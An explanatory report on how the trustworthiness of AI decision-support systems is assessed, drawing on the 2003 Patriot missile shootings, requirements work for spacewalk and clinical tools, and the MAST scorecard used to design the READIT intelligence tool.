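# How the trustworthiness of AI decision-support systems is assessed, from first requirements to use in the field

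## What is being assessed when a decision-support system is called trustworthy?

An AI decision-support system gives information or advice to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients at risk of getting worse, and border officers use them to compare a traveller's face with their passport photo. Assessing a system's trustworthiness means judging how far it deserves trust for a given task, with given users, in a given setting. Testing the software is only part of this, because the result also depends on the users, who may follow wrong advice or reject right advice, and on the conditions they work in. Assessors therefore collect evidence at many points, from the first statement of what a system should do to the years after its release, and their methods do not all measure the same thing.

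### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a Royal Air Force Tornado was starting its descent towards an air base in Kuwait when a US Army missile destroyed it and killed both crew. The missile came from a Patriot battery, a ground-based air defence unit whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement.

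The classification software need not have malfunctioned. The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and the missing reply, and its criteria were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A descending Tornado also met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to the known threat from Iraq. It found other causes too. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for another identification mode, which all Coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew saw little of the wider airspace. They had been trained to engage early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the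 aircraft as its path changed.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the crew had less than ten seconds, not a minute. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it, and John Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory.) Either way, the crew had little time to check. By Hawley's count, US Patriot units fired in eleven engagements during the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft, killing three people. He explains the shootings partly by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. That term only loosely describes the Tornado shooting, since the Patriot crew had few such signs. Hawley puts more weight on decisions that others had made years before. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified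 its targets, but developers did not fully fix the problem and trainers did not teach operators about it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could.

In the other shooting, of a US Navy F/A-18, the system fired without anyone approving its advice. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept their launchers on standby as a safeguard but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the first available launcher fired automatically. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each engagement; in automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. Whether Patriot is a decision-support system therefore depends on the mode it is in.

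Patriot is older than most of what people now call AI, but it fits the broad definition in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That definition covers any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

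Most research on the subject starts from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they could come to harm. Reliance is the observable act of following the system's advice. Lee and See separate the two because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect what people do. An operator may trust a system but have no time to use it. A trust questionnaire is therefore poor evidence about reliance. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent, the reverse of what one would expect if attitude simply drove behaviour.

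Over-reliance means following incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts accordingly. A high or low rate of agreement with the system does not show that a person's reliance is appropriate.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the system's capability along one axis and trust along the other. On the diagonal the two agree; above it lies overtrust, and below it distrust. They add that trust can be too coarse. If a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust, the trust has poor resolution. If a person trusts the whole system equally, although some of its functions work better than others, the trust lacks specificity. A Patriot crew with well-calibrated, specific trust might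 have accepted the computer's word on ballistic missiles and doubted it on anti-radiation missiles. (Model calibration is a different thing, despite the name: the match between a model's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20 per cent risk, about a fifth fall ill.)

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar graph, with the axes renamed actual and perceived trustworthiness. Wong, Han and colleagues object that computer scientists study actual trustworthiness and human-factors researchers study perceived trustworthiness, in separate frameworks and seldom on the same task. This separation is a problem for assessment because a developer who adds a persuasive explanation to the screen may raise every score for perceived trustworthiness without making the system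 any less error-prone.

Lee and See sort the information that a person's trust should rest on into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are now using it as they intended. When people lack one kind of information, they infer it from another. For example, they assume that a system with a good record uses a sound method.

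Patriot shows how that inference can mislead. Crews judged the system's performance by its apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, which Hawley says encouraged a culture of trusting it without question. They knew too little about its process because the test results on misclassification never reached their training. The problem with purpose was worse. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s designed to meet the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly that high, but there were a great many over Kuwait.

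### Accuracy and the goal of the system

A decision-support system is aligned with its intended goals if it improves decisions in the way its makers intended. Assessing this requires looking at the decisions, because a model can be accurate without improving them in that way.

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to help nurses reach deteriorating patients sooner. Of 1,000 patients, 50 deteriorate. The model flags 45 of these and 15 patients who are fine, so it classifies 980 patients correctly. But it relies heavily on blood tests that doctors order once they are already worried, and for 43 of the 45 patients, staff had called for help before the flag appeared. Only 17 flags could alert staff to something new, and 15 of those are false. Although the model is 98 per cent accurate, the most the hospital can gain is earlier help for two patients, which has to be weighed against the time and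 attention staff give to false alarms.

The official assessment of Patriot shows the same gap. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged its missile defence a "substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of the missiles did any damage. But the Board also found that the system's operating philosophy and software were a poor match for the war. A largely automatic protocol suits heavy missile attacks, whereas Iraq saw nine missiles in thirty days, among some 41,000 Coalition flights. With about 60 batteries in the field, batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. At two million such observations, an error rate of one in a million still yields two misidentified aircraft on average. Judging whether that rate is acceptable therefore requires knowing how many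 friendly aircraft will be in the sky.

Engineers divide part of this assessment into verification, which checks whether a system meets its written specification, and validation, which checks whether it is right for its use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, uses the ISO 9000 definition of validation, which requires objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. The Tornado met every criterion in Patriot's classifier, and the classifier responded as specified, so it would have passed a verification test on this point. But the specification described anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the system was being used in Iraq. Because validation applies to a specific use, it lapses when that use changes, even if the code stays the same.

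### What assessors can check at each stage

How much an assessor can learn depends on what there is to examine. The stages below are in rough order, though real projects return to earlier ones.

| Stage | What exists | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | An idea of which decision needs help | Whether advice could change the decision, and who would bear the cost of errors |
| Requirements | Design requirements: testable statements of what the system must do or show | Whether they follow from the work, and whether a system could fail them |
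| Mock-up | Screens without a working model | Whether users understand the advice; how the design rates on a scorecard, a fixed list of criteria |
| Model | A model without users | Accuracy against the ground truth (the answer that scorers treat as correct); model calibration |
| Prototype | A model with an interface and test users | Reliance; joint performance, meaning how well person and system decide together; complementarity, where they do better together than either does alone |
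| Live trial | The system in a real setting | In a silent trial, which hides the output from those who decide, performance on live cases; with the output visible, effects on decisions |
| Release | The system in routine use | The assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is acceptable for a stated use; then drift, a change in data, users or setting that alters performance |
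| Update | A new version, or a new role for the old one | Which of the earlier evidence still holds |
| Retirement | A system on its way out | Whether people can still do the task without it |

Mistakes at the concept stage are the hardest to undo. Hawley points to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which spent more than $3.5 billion on an automated air traffic control system before controllers' reluctance and poor test results ended the project. Patriot's problems developed more slowly. Over 25 years of upgrades, its operators gradually went from running the equipment to supervising it, but the assessments changed little and still focused on controls, displays and users' answers to questionnaires. When tests did reveal problems in how people performed, officials tended to classify them as training issues to deal with later, and most got no further attention. Even in a test of the software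 that the Army developed after the shootings, Hawley's team saw conditions like those of 2003 recur far too often.

### Three accounts of trustworthiness

So far in this report, trustworthiness has meant how much a system deserves trust for a particular task, group of users and setting. People who work on the subject disagree about what kind of thing that is.

For many regulators and engineers it is a set of properties. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

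- validity and reliability: it does the job it is meant for, and goes on doing it
- safety: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
- security and resilience: it resists attacks and recovers from unexpected events
- accountability and transparency: people can find out how it was made and used, and someone answers for the results
- explainability and interpretability: users can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
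- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control

In NIST's list of characteristics, validity and reliability form the base, and accountability and transparency bear on all the rest. A list is useful because an assessor can choose a measure for each entry and get a result that another assessor could dispute. But NIST also calls trustworthiness "a social concept", warns that handling the characteristics one at a time will not secure it, and expects them to conflict, as when a more accurate model is harder to interpret. Critics who sometimes treat the list as a mere checklist are therefore being unfair. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement, and concedes that analysis can expose a trade-off without showing how to settle it. Two assessors could therefore follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite verdicts on the same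 system.

The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising version 1.0 after the White House told it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. These changes may affect the wording on fairness. In April 2026, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a version for critical infrastructure.

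Khashu (2026), in *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, argues that trustworthiness arises from the model, the workflow and the oversight together, not from the model alone. Nobody can therefore fully establish it before deployment, and the hospital has to keep producing it. Khashu, who works for the American hospital company HCA Healthcare, would have assessors ask which decision the system serves, who may override it, whether its failures are visible and who has the authority to switch it off. The paper is conceptual and reports no tests of these ideas, but the Patriot inquiry lends them some support. The Ministry of Defence board thought a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft, and the crew lacked that picture because equipment was in transit. With a data link, the same classifier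 would have been part of a safer system. A drawback of Khashu's view is that it spreads responsibility, so a vendor can always blame the ward, and a buyer has little basis for comparing two products.

A more radical view in philosophy is that machines are the wrong objects of trust because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026) accept this view in *Beyond the algorithm*, but keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it is the field's established term. In thirteen interviews with developers, clinicians and patient representatives in cancer imaging, they found that trustworthiness developed through interactions between people. The interviews are good evidence of how those people understand trust, but not of which imaging systems make fewer mistakes.

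Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, describe trust as a moral relationship in which one party accepts being vulnerable and the other takes on duties of honesty and respect. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that sees a person as formed through relationships with others. They argue that trusting an AI system means trusting the people behind it, and that those who have experienced discrimination or surveillance may be right to refuse, however many standards the product meets. They ask developers to work with communities over the long term, and to record whom they consulted and how those people's values entered the design. These practices don't measure how often a system is wrong, so a community could have excellent relations with the developers of an inaccurate model.

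This definition does include people whom the others leave out. Lee and See write about the operator's trust. The Tornado's crew never saw the Patriot display and had no say in the system's criteria, but they were the ones at risk. They had trusted the competence of the people who planned the airspace and ran the batteries. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, saying he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army had trained them to do.

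## How are design requirements drawn from the work the system will support?

The Patriot missile system's classifier was a poor fit for the war in Iraq even before it was used, because its criteria were too broad. Analysts try to prevent such errors by first studying the work a system will support and deriving design requirements from it. Assessors judge the design against these requirements, so a mistake in them can affect every later test.

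### Interviews about hard cases

Skilled people often struggle to explain how they make decisions, and written procedures mostly describe routine cases. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what thinking a job requires. The best established is the critical decision method, an interview of up to two hours about one difficult incident the expert handled. The interviewer hears the story, arranges it on a timeline, then goes back through it, asking what the expert noticed at each point, what they took it to mean and what they did. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, explains that asking about a real event helps experts recall details they could not otherwise put into words.

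At Cincinnati Children's Hospital, a team that Militello had trained used the method to learn how doctors recognise sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and is easy to miss early. The team collected 23 incidents from 14 interviews, and at least two analysts listed the cues in each incident. Capillary refill, the time colour takes to return to pressed skin, proved important. Doctors assessed it in different ways, so the team drew up an inventory of what they looked for. The hospital used the results for training. A designer could use the same inventory to decide what a sepsis alert should display beside its warning.

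The method depends on memory, and experts can only describe incidents they know about. If a doctor sends a child home with sepsis and never hears what happened, that case won't come up.

It also takes practice to run these interviews well. In 1998 Militello and Robert Hutton published applied cognitive task analysis, a simpler set of techniques for the US Navy. In the task diagram, an expert breaks the job into three to six steps and picks out those that need difficult thinking, usually within 20 minutes. In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for short examples of expertise, such as spotting an anomaly or working around faulty equipment. In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared scenario and then discusses the cues, the decisions and the mistakes a beginner might make. The techniques produce tables that a designer can use fairly quickly. However, they give less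 detail than a long interview, and a simulation can only bring out difficulties that its author thought to include.

### Mapping the task and its constraints

Hierarchical task analysis is a more traditional approach. *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* (Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as breaking a task down into objectives, sub-objectives, operations and plans. For the hypothetical hospital in the previous section, an analyst would put "get help to deteriorating patients" at the top and "take vital signs", "judge whether the patient is getting worse" and "call for help" below it, with a plan for when to do each. The result shows where in the task a system's advice would arrive. In that hospital, it would have shown that the blood tests came after the doctors' first worries, which suggests that a model relying on those tests would often be late.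 But the diagram reduces "judge whether the patient is getting worse" to one box, so it doesn't show how hard that judgement is or how a good nurse makes it.

In cognitive work analysis, the analyst maps the purposes, physical limits, equipment and organisation that constrain a job. People may do the job in many ways, but always within these constraints. The resulting models of the work are still far from a finished screen design. Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, acknowledge that the method often has to be combined with others to produce a design. Their study of spacewalks shows in unusual detail how to get from the models to requirements.

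### From a spacewalk to a requirement

During a spacewalk today, a large team on the ground helps the astronauts and often has to step in. Miller (2017), in *Design and Development of Support Systems for Future Human Extravehicular Activity*, reports that 110 of the 391 spacewalks NASA had performed by July 2016 involved significant incidents, such as injuries and equipment faults. A signal from Mars takes 4 to 20 minutes to reach Earth, so an astronaut inside the spacecraft there would have to take over much of the ground team's work. Matthew Miller, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, and Karen Feigh, a professor there, set out to find out what support that astronaut would need.

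According to Scientia's *Working in Space* (2018), Miller spent forty weeks at NASA's Johnson Space Center over four years and observed three spacewalks and a training exercise. Miller also interviewed flight controllers and studied footage going back to Apollo. From this, the researchers built several models. One traced who passes what information to whom. Another, an abstraction hierarchy, linked the purposes of the work to the physical equipment. Its upper levels should remain true if NASA replaces all the equipment. Managing the timeline and monitoring life support stood out because controllers do both throughout a spacewalk and weigh them in their other decisions.

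For these functions, the researchers drew decision ladders, which set out what a person needs to know to reach a decision. They wrote each item as a question and had controllers check the questions individually. They paid less attention to how controllers currently find the answers, because that depends on today's tools. From each question they then derived at least one pair of requirements. *Decision Support System Requirements Definition for Human Extravehicular Activity* (Miller, McGuire and Feigh, 2017) had proposed this format, which is meant to fit ordinary systems engineering. Each pair consists of a cognitive work requirement, which specifies a demand, task or decision the operator needs support with, and an information relationship requirement, which specifies the context that makes data usable to the operator.

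The table follows the timeline finding through the chain. The wording of the two requirements is illustrative.

| Link in the chain | Managing the timeline |
|---|---|
| Field observation | Controllers base decisions on the latest state of the timeline, whatever else they are dealing with |
| Cognitive demand | Knowing how far the crew has got and how much time it has in hand |
| Cognitive work requirement | The system must help the operator track progress and judge the time in hand |
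| Information relationship requirement | The system must show elapsed time and completed steps in relation to the plan |
| Design | The operator clicks off each completed step, and the software recalculates progress and time in hand |
| Measure | Operators' performance in a simulated spacewalk, and their ratings of the system |
| Pass mark | Left to the researchers' discretion |

Engineers expect a requirement to be necessary, correct, unambiguous and traceable to its origin, among other qualities. Miller and Feigh judged that their requirements met this standard except for verifiability and feasibility, which they left for later stages. They also say it is up to the researcher to choose the criteria for assessing a design. This is a serious gap, because a system cannot clearly fail a requirement that has no pass mark.

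Analysts can derive part of a pass mark from the work. Suppose the plan gets a crew back inside with 30 minutes of oxygen to spare. If the operator overestimates the time in hand by 10 minutes and the crew uses it all, they still get back safely, but with an error of 40 minutes they would not. An analyst might therefore require an error of no more than 10 minutes in 99 checks out of 100. The 10-minute limit is based on the oxygen supply and leaves a margin, but the 99 is a judgement about acceptable risk that must be made by someone with the authority to accept it. Target ratings on a scorecard require the same kind of judgement.

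### Dividing the work and looking for failures

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a task go to the person and which to the machine. Zinsli and colleagues, a Swiss group working on systems for electricity, rail and air traffic, want developers to do this before designing any screens. They argue that a good interface cannot make up for giving people a role that no human could perform, such as checking the output of a model that handles far more data than a person can. An AI's remaining errors also become harder to spot as it improves.

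One procedure starts with a description of the current task. The team then lists possible AI functions for each part of the task, separating those that support the person from those that replace them, and works out what work would be left for the person. It rates the resulting role as low, medium or high on knowledge and on learning. A high rating for knowledge means that people regularly use the expertise the task requires. A high rating for learning means that they gain experience, reflect on it and can try out what they have learned. The team repeats the process until the role is acceptable, and only then designs how the person and the machine will work together.

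One example is a fictitious heating company that wants AI to help it prepare quotations. If AI analysed the project data and wrote the system requirements, the planners would lose the background knowledge they need to check the result. In the redesign, planners analyse the data themselves and propose heating systems, and the AI lists evidence for and against each proposal. This should maintain their skills. But the company wanted AI partly because it had too many old quotations to make use of. The redesign doesn't solve that problem, so a real company might well reject it.

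Failure mode and effects analysis adds requirements that people may not mention when they describe their work. The team goes through each step or component and asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. For a hospital model, one failure might be that a risk score looks current when the patient's blood pressure reading is four hours old. The team would then require the screen to show the age of the oldest reading behind the score.

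Teams commonly rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the ratings to set priorities. The products can be misleading, because a deadly failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 3 for detection scores 60, the same as a nuisance rated 3, 5 and 4. The method also tends to treat failures one at a time. Several faults combined to cause the loss of the Tornado, and each could easily have looked tolerable in its own row of a table.

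### Decision-centred design in a clinic

Trying to support every part of a job can produce a very long list of requirements. Decision-centred design instead concentrates on difficult decisions and unexpected situations. Militello used it to develop an application for colorectal cancer screening in the United States. In 2012, only 65 per cent of eligible adults there were up to date with their tests, despite electronic reminders to clinicians.

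The team observed and interviewed primary care clinicians. Past results were scattered among progress notes, laboratory reports and specialists' letters, and some clinicians gave up searching and asked the patient, who often misremembered. The team identified six requirements. Clinicians needed to tell whether a patient was due for routine screening or needed surveillance because of earlier findings, since this changes what they look up and how they discuss the options. They also needed to see the whole testing history, to know whether a test they had ordered had been done, and to notice conditions or medicines that might rule out a particular test. Most of this information was already in the electronic record, so the team built software that collected it on one screen, with a timeline and links to the full reports.

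Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit*, set out a similar process for US defence projects. The toolkit, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, arranges the methods in a cycle of gather, analyse, design and evaluate. In a project of six to twelve months, a team might:

- gather material with the critical decision method or applied cognitive task analysis
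- analyse it by theme and put the main decisions and their requirements in a table
- design with users in joint sessions, and turn the ideas into storyboards
- evaluate mock-ups in a structured review with a "cognitive wall walk", and by checking them against established design principles

The toolkit draws on Hallmark, a US military research programme on command and control in space, where MITRE had used these methods since 2015. Most of that work was evaluation. Dominguez and colleagues thought an early model of the operators' workflow would have helped with training, choosing suppliers and fitting the tools together. Competition between the two evaluation teams also kept them from sharing findings.

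### Who gets asked

Developers can follow all of these steps and still get the wrong requirements if they ask the wrong people. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a system's output and act on it within their existing routines, and their needs varied with their role and the clinical situation. They also valued new insights that suited the case in front of them. The AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance metrics.

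A developer who consults only other developers will therefore probably design a screen full of accuracy figures. It would be better to interview the groups separately, recruit clinicians from each role that will use the system, and record whose need each requirement serves. The experts' answers still matter, because the hospital needs accuracy figures to decide whether to buy the system, even if a nurse on a night shift does not need them. Some needs have to be met outside the software. For example, the clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors, which is a matter for the hospital and the law.

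Sixteen interviews in one country cannot show how common these differences are, and the information people ask for may not improve their decisions. Two complementary studies of spacewalks show how the choice of participants shapes the result. Miller's interviews with flight controllers led to requirements for a workstation inside the spacecraft. *Identifying cognitive capabilities required for optimal surface extravehicular activity performance* reports a cognitive task analysis with 15 astronauts and other experts, which identified the mental abilities that astronauts need on the surface.

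### Whether the effort pays off

The spacewalk researchers built a baseline prototype, which used paper timelines and present-day displays, and an advanced one, Marvin, which calculated progress automatically. Scientia reports that 64 per cent of participants rated the baseline only "slightly" effective for managing tasks, and that nearly all measures of performance favoured Marvin. The experiment is much better evidence for the design than for the requirements, although Georgia Tech's *Decision Support System Development For Human Extravehicular Activity*, a notice about Miller's thesis, presents it as a test of both. Miller and Feigh built both prototypes to meet the same requirements, so comparing them cannot show whether those requirements were the right ones. The participants were also new to spacewalk operations.

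The screening application offers a more useful comparison because the team tested it against an ordinary record system. Ten clinicians at a Veterans Health Administration medical centre worked through mock cases and answered questions about the patients' data. With the application, they scored 9.15 on average for accuracy, against 6.95 with the record system alone, and took 29 per cent less time. They opened between three and four screens, down from more than ten. The experiment did not establish whether clinicians recommended better tests, or whether more patients had them.

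Both tools are also simpler than many AI systems. Marvin does arithmetic on a timeline, and the application mainly gathers facts that are already in the record. Neither result shows that requirements found in this way help people recognise a model's bad advice. Neither project tested the approach itself, either. That would require giving two teams the same brief and budget, having only one study the work first, and comparing the decisions people made with each system. In *Proposing an Integrated Process Model for Designing Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Wolf, Morisse and Meister (2025) combine decision-centred design with two related approaches, and they describe better decisions only as a hypothesised outcome.

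There is some evidence that the interviews are reliable. Militello cites a 1987 study in which people described the same incidents in the same way three and five months later, and others in which analysts agreed on how to code the material. Nurses who had not taken part in one set of interviews judged the findings accurate and useful. In the evaluation of applied cognitive task analysis, 23 graduate students interviewed firefighters or naval technicians after a six-hour workshop, and assessors found that the students had gathered relevant information about thinking in those jobs. None of this shows that two independent teams would write the same requirements, because analysts who agree on what a transcript contains may still disagree about what a screen should show.

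These methods differ widely in the time and people they need. A task diagram takes minutes, but the modelling in the spacewalk study took about two years, and each laboratory session needed a researcher and two stand-in astronauts as well as the participant. For most projects, a few interviews and a task diagram are probably the best place to start. In the hypothetical hospital, a day of asking nurses about recent emergencies could have exposed the problem with the blood tests. Longer studies are easier to justify when errors can kill and nobody has yet done the job in its future form.

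### Requirements for work that does not exist yet

A new system changes the work that analysts studied to design it. Miller and Feigh call this the envisioned world problem, a term from earlier researchers who warned that descriptions of future work tend to be vague and that advocates of a new system are too confident about its effects. For example, controllers in Houston can explain how they manage a spacewalk today, but no astronaut has ever had to manage one alone while signals take up to 20 minutes to reach Earth.

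Miller and Feigh recommend that analysts first imagine the future job done with today's tools, see where those tools fall short, and only then propose new ones. For this purpose, the baseline prototype gave the astronaut inside the spacecraft present-day paper and displays, with a simulated five-minute delay on text messages to mission control. The researchers also joined NASA's simulated missions on Earth, where they could observe the future job on a larger scale before building a simpler version in the laboratory. They used Apollo records to make the timing of tasks vary realistically.

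This approach assumes that most of the constraints on today's work will still apply. That assumption is safe for constraints such as oxygen, but less so for how the work is organised. Miller listed the division of responsibility and authority among the flight team as an open question. A system may need different requirements if the astronaut it advises has the final say than if the astronaut must wait for a decision from Houston.

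Militello has combined interviews with work analysis and computer simulation to make such predictions more concrete. In a nine-month project on future US Army helicopters, the team concluded that attack and reconnaissance missions would still need full crews, while smaller crews might manage predictable resupply flights. Later trials could prove these claims wrong, which makes them more useful than a general promise that automation will reduce workload. The method is labour-intensive, however, and Militello is looking for ways to use it on a larger scale.

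Requirements for future work need to be retested once people start adapting to the system, as Patriot's operators did. Miller and Feigh did not fully apply their laboratory results back in the larger simulations, where astronauts and mission teams would have had more freedom to change how they worked.

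## Can a scorecard guide design, and does a high score show trustworthiness?

The spacewalk researchers wrote requirements but left assessors to decide what counted as meeting them. With a scorecard, the design team can set that standard in advance by using the ready-made ratings to choose a target for each criterion. The team then designs towards those targets and has outsiders rate the result. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is a useful case because researchers have used it to design two systems and measured how well people worked with them.

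### Nine standards from intelligence reporting

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) sets nine standards for analytic reports by US intelligence agencies. For example, analysts must describe how reliable their sources are and distinguish evidence from assumptions. In 2019, a team in a public-private exchange programme sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security reasoned that software that sorts and summarises intelligence is also doing analysis, so assessors could mark it in a similar way. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) presented the resulting scorecard in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*. It adapts the department's form for evaluating human analysts, which has four levels: 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) and 3 (excellent).

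The table lists the criteria. The last column gives examples from READIT, a text-analysis tool that researchers later designed around the scorecard.

| Criterion | What the rater judges | A READIT feature meant to earn a high mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether users can see the sources and methods behind a result | A data sheet on the training data and its possible biases |
| Uncertainty | Whether the system shows how unsure a result is, and why | Numerical scores for how closely topics are related |
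| Distinguishing | Whether users can tell results from the underlying data | Original documents alongside the summaries |
| Analysis of alternatives | Whether the system offers other plausible results | An option to reorder topics by similarity |
| Customer relevance | Whether the output helps this user with this task | Filters for place and topic |
| Logic | Whether users can follow how the system reached a result | Notes on how the software prepares the documents |
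| Change | Whether users can compare a result with earlier analysis | Information on similar searches by other agencies |
| Accuracy | Whether judgements are as accurate as the information allows | Test results, and full documents for checking the summaries |
| Visualisation | Whether graphics make the result clearer | Topic bubbles, a similarity grid and a timeline |

The list is a useful prompt for designers. For example, a designer who took "analysis of alternatives" seriously might have given the Patriot crew a reminder that a descending aircraft can look like an anti-radiation missile.

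None of MAST's nine criteria covers security or privacy, or requires developers to show that a system works equally well for different groups of people. A system could therefore score "excellent" on every criterion without anyone having compared its performance across groups. That comparison matters at an airport. According to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), a Department of Homeland Security report found that the face-matching technology at some US airports was more than 99 per cent accurate, but that volunteers who identified as Black had the lowest success rate, at 98 per cent.

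The directive's accuracy criterion is weaker than its name suggests, because it mostly concerns how clearly an analyst states what is likely to happen and when. That makes some sense for human forecasts, which can take years to prove right or wrong, but anyone with labelled photographs can quickly count a face-matching system's errors.

Blasch and colleagues rated three existing tools to show how the scorecard works. They based the ratings on earlier accounts of user tests and call them notional. One tool, which links chat messages to moving objects in surveillance video, got 3 for accuracy because users could check its results by eye. WATCHMAN, a platform for searching several years of documents, got 2 for accuracy because it provided some narratives drawn from several sources. Neither scorecard includes an error rate.

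The marks add up to 17 out of 27 for the video tool and 25 for WATCHMAN, but the higher total doesn't make WATCHMAN more trustworthy. The video tool got 0 for alternatives, which Blasch and colleagues considered acceptable because people watching live events have little time to weigh options. They leave users to decide what level of performance is acceptable. They also suggest that someone who sees a scorecard with most of its ratings certified could reasonably trust the tool to meet their needs, which is a much stronger claim and needs evidence.

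### Designing towards a target

Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *PADTHAI-MM*, turned the scorecard into a design method. The name is short for "Principles-based Approach for Designing Trustworthy, Human-centered AI using MAST Methodology". After a preliminary step, which they number 0, there are nine more:

0. Talk to the people who do the work, and find an opportunity for AI to help.
1. Break the work into tasks, for instance with hierarchical task analysis, and decide what the system should do and how many errors are tolerable.
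2. Decide how much each MAST criterion matters, and set a target rating for each one and for the total.
3. Think up features, and estimate how much each would contribute to the ratings.
4. Combine the features into mock-ups of the whole system, checking that they do not confuse users or crowd the screen.
5. Show the mock-ups to people outside the team, without telling them the design goals, and collect their ratings.
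6. Compare the ratings with the targets, then choose which designs to prototype, rework or drop. If none meets any of the goals, go back to step 1.
7. Build working prototypes with the core functions.
8. Have likely users carry out realistic tasks with the prototypes and rate them.
9. Decide whether to implement a prototype, refine it or return to an idea the team rejected earlier.

Much of this is ordinary product development. The scorecard adds a number to aim for at step 2 and a way for outsiders to check it at steps 5 and 8. The method also makes the team record which feature serves which criterion, so they can trace a low rating to the part of the design that needs work.

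However, its priorities are questionable. Cohen and colleagues require teams to collect MAST ratings of their mock-ups, but only "highly" encourage them to measure whether a prototype improves people's decisions. A busy team might well skip that measurement, although it provides better evidence than the ratings.

### How READIT met its targets and was still impracticable

Cohen and colleagues, most of them at Arizona State University, tried the method on READIT, the Reporting Assistant for Defense and Intelligence Tasks. They planned a high-MAST version meant to rate "excellent" on all nine criteria and a low-MAST version meant to rate "fair", with just enough features for an analyst to do the job.

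The original idea for READIT was a tool for monitoring social media. An analyst would type in keywords, and the tool would find relevant posts, work out which were most influential and summarise them. For the high-MAST version, the team added features to address particular criteria. For example, a diagnostics panel would flag possible disinformation, and an alert would suggest trying other keywords when the posts behind a summary were too unreliable. The low-MAST version had little more than a search bar and a list of results.

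The team tested the mock-ups on 43 people recruited online. Each participant imagined being an intelligence analyst and watched a narrated tour of one version, but could not operate it. The team removed anyone who failed a short quiz on what they had seen. The 17 people who saw the high-MAST version gave higher ratings on every criterion except customer relevance, eight of the nine, than the 26 who saw the low-MAST version. The high-MAST group also trusted their version more, and the two groups found the versions about equally usable. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the design had met its MAST targets.

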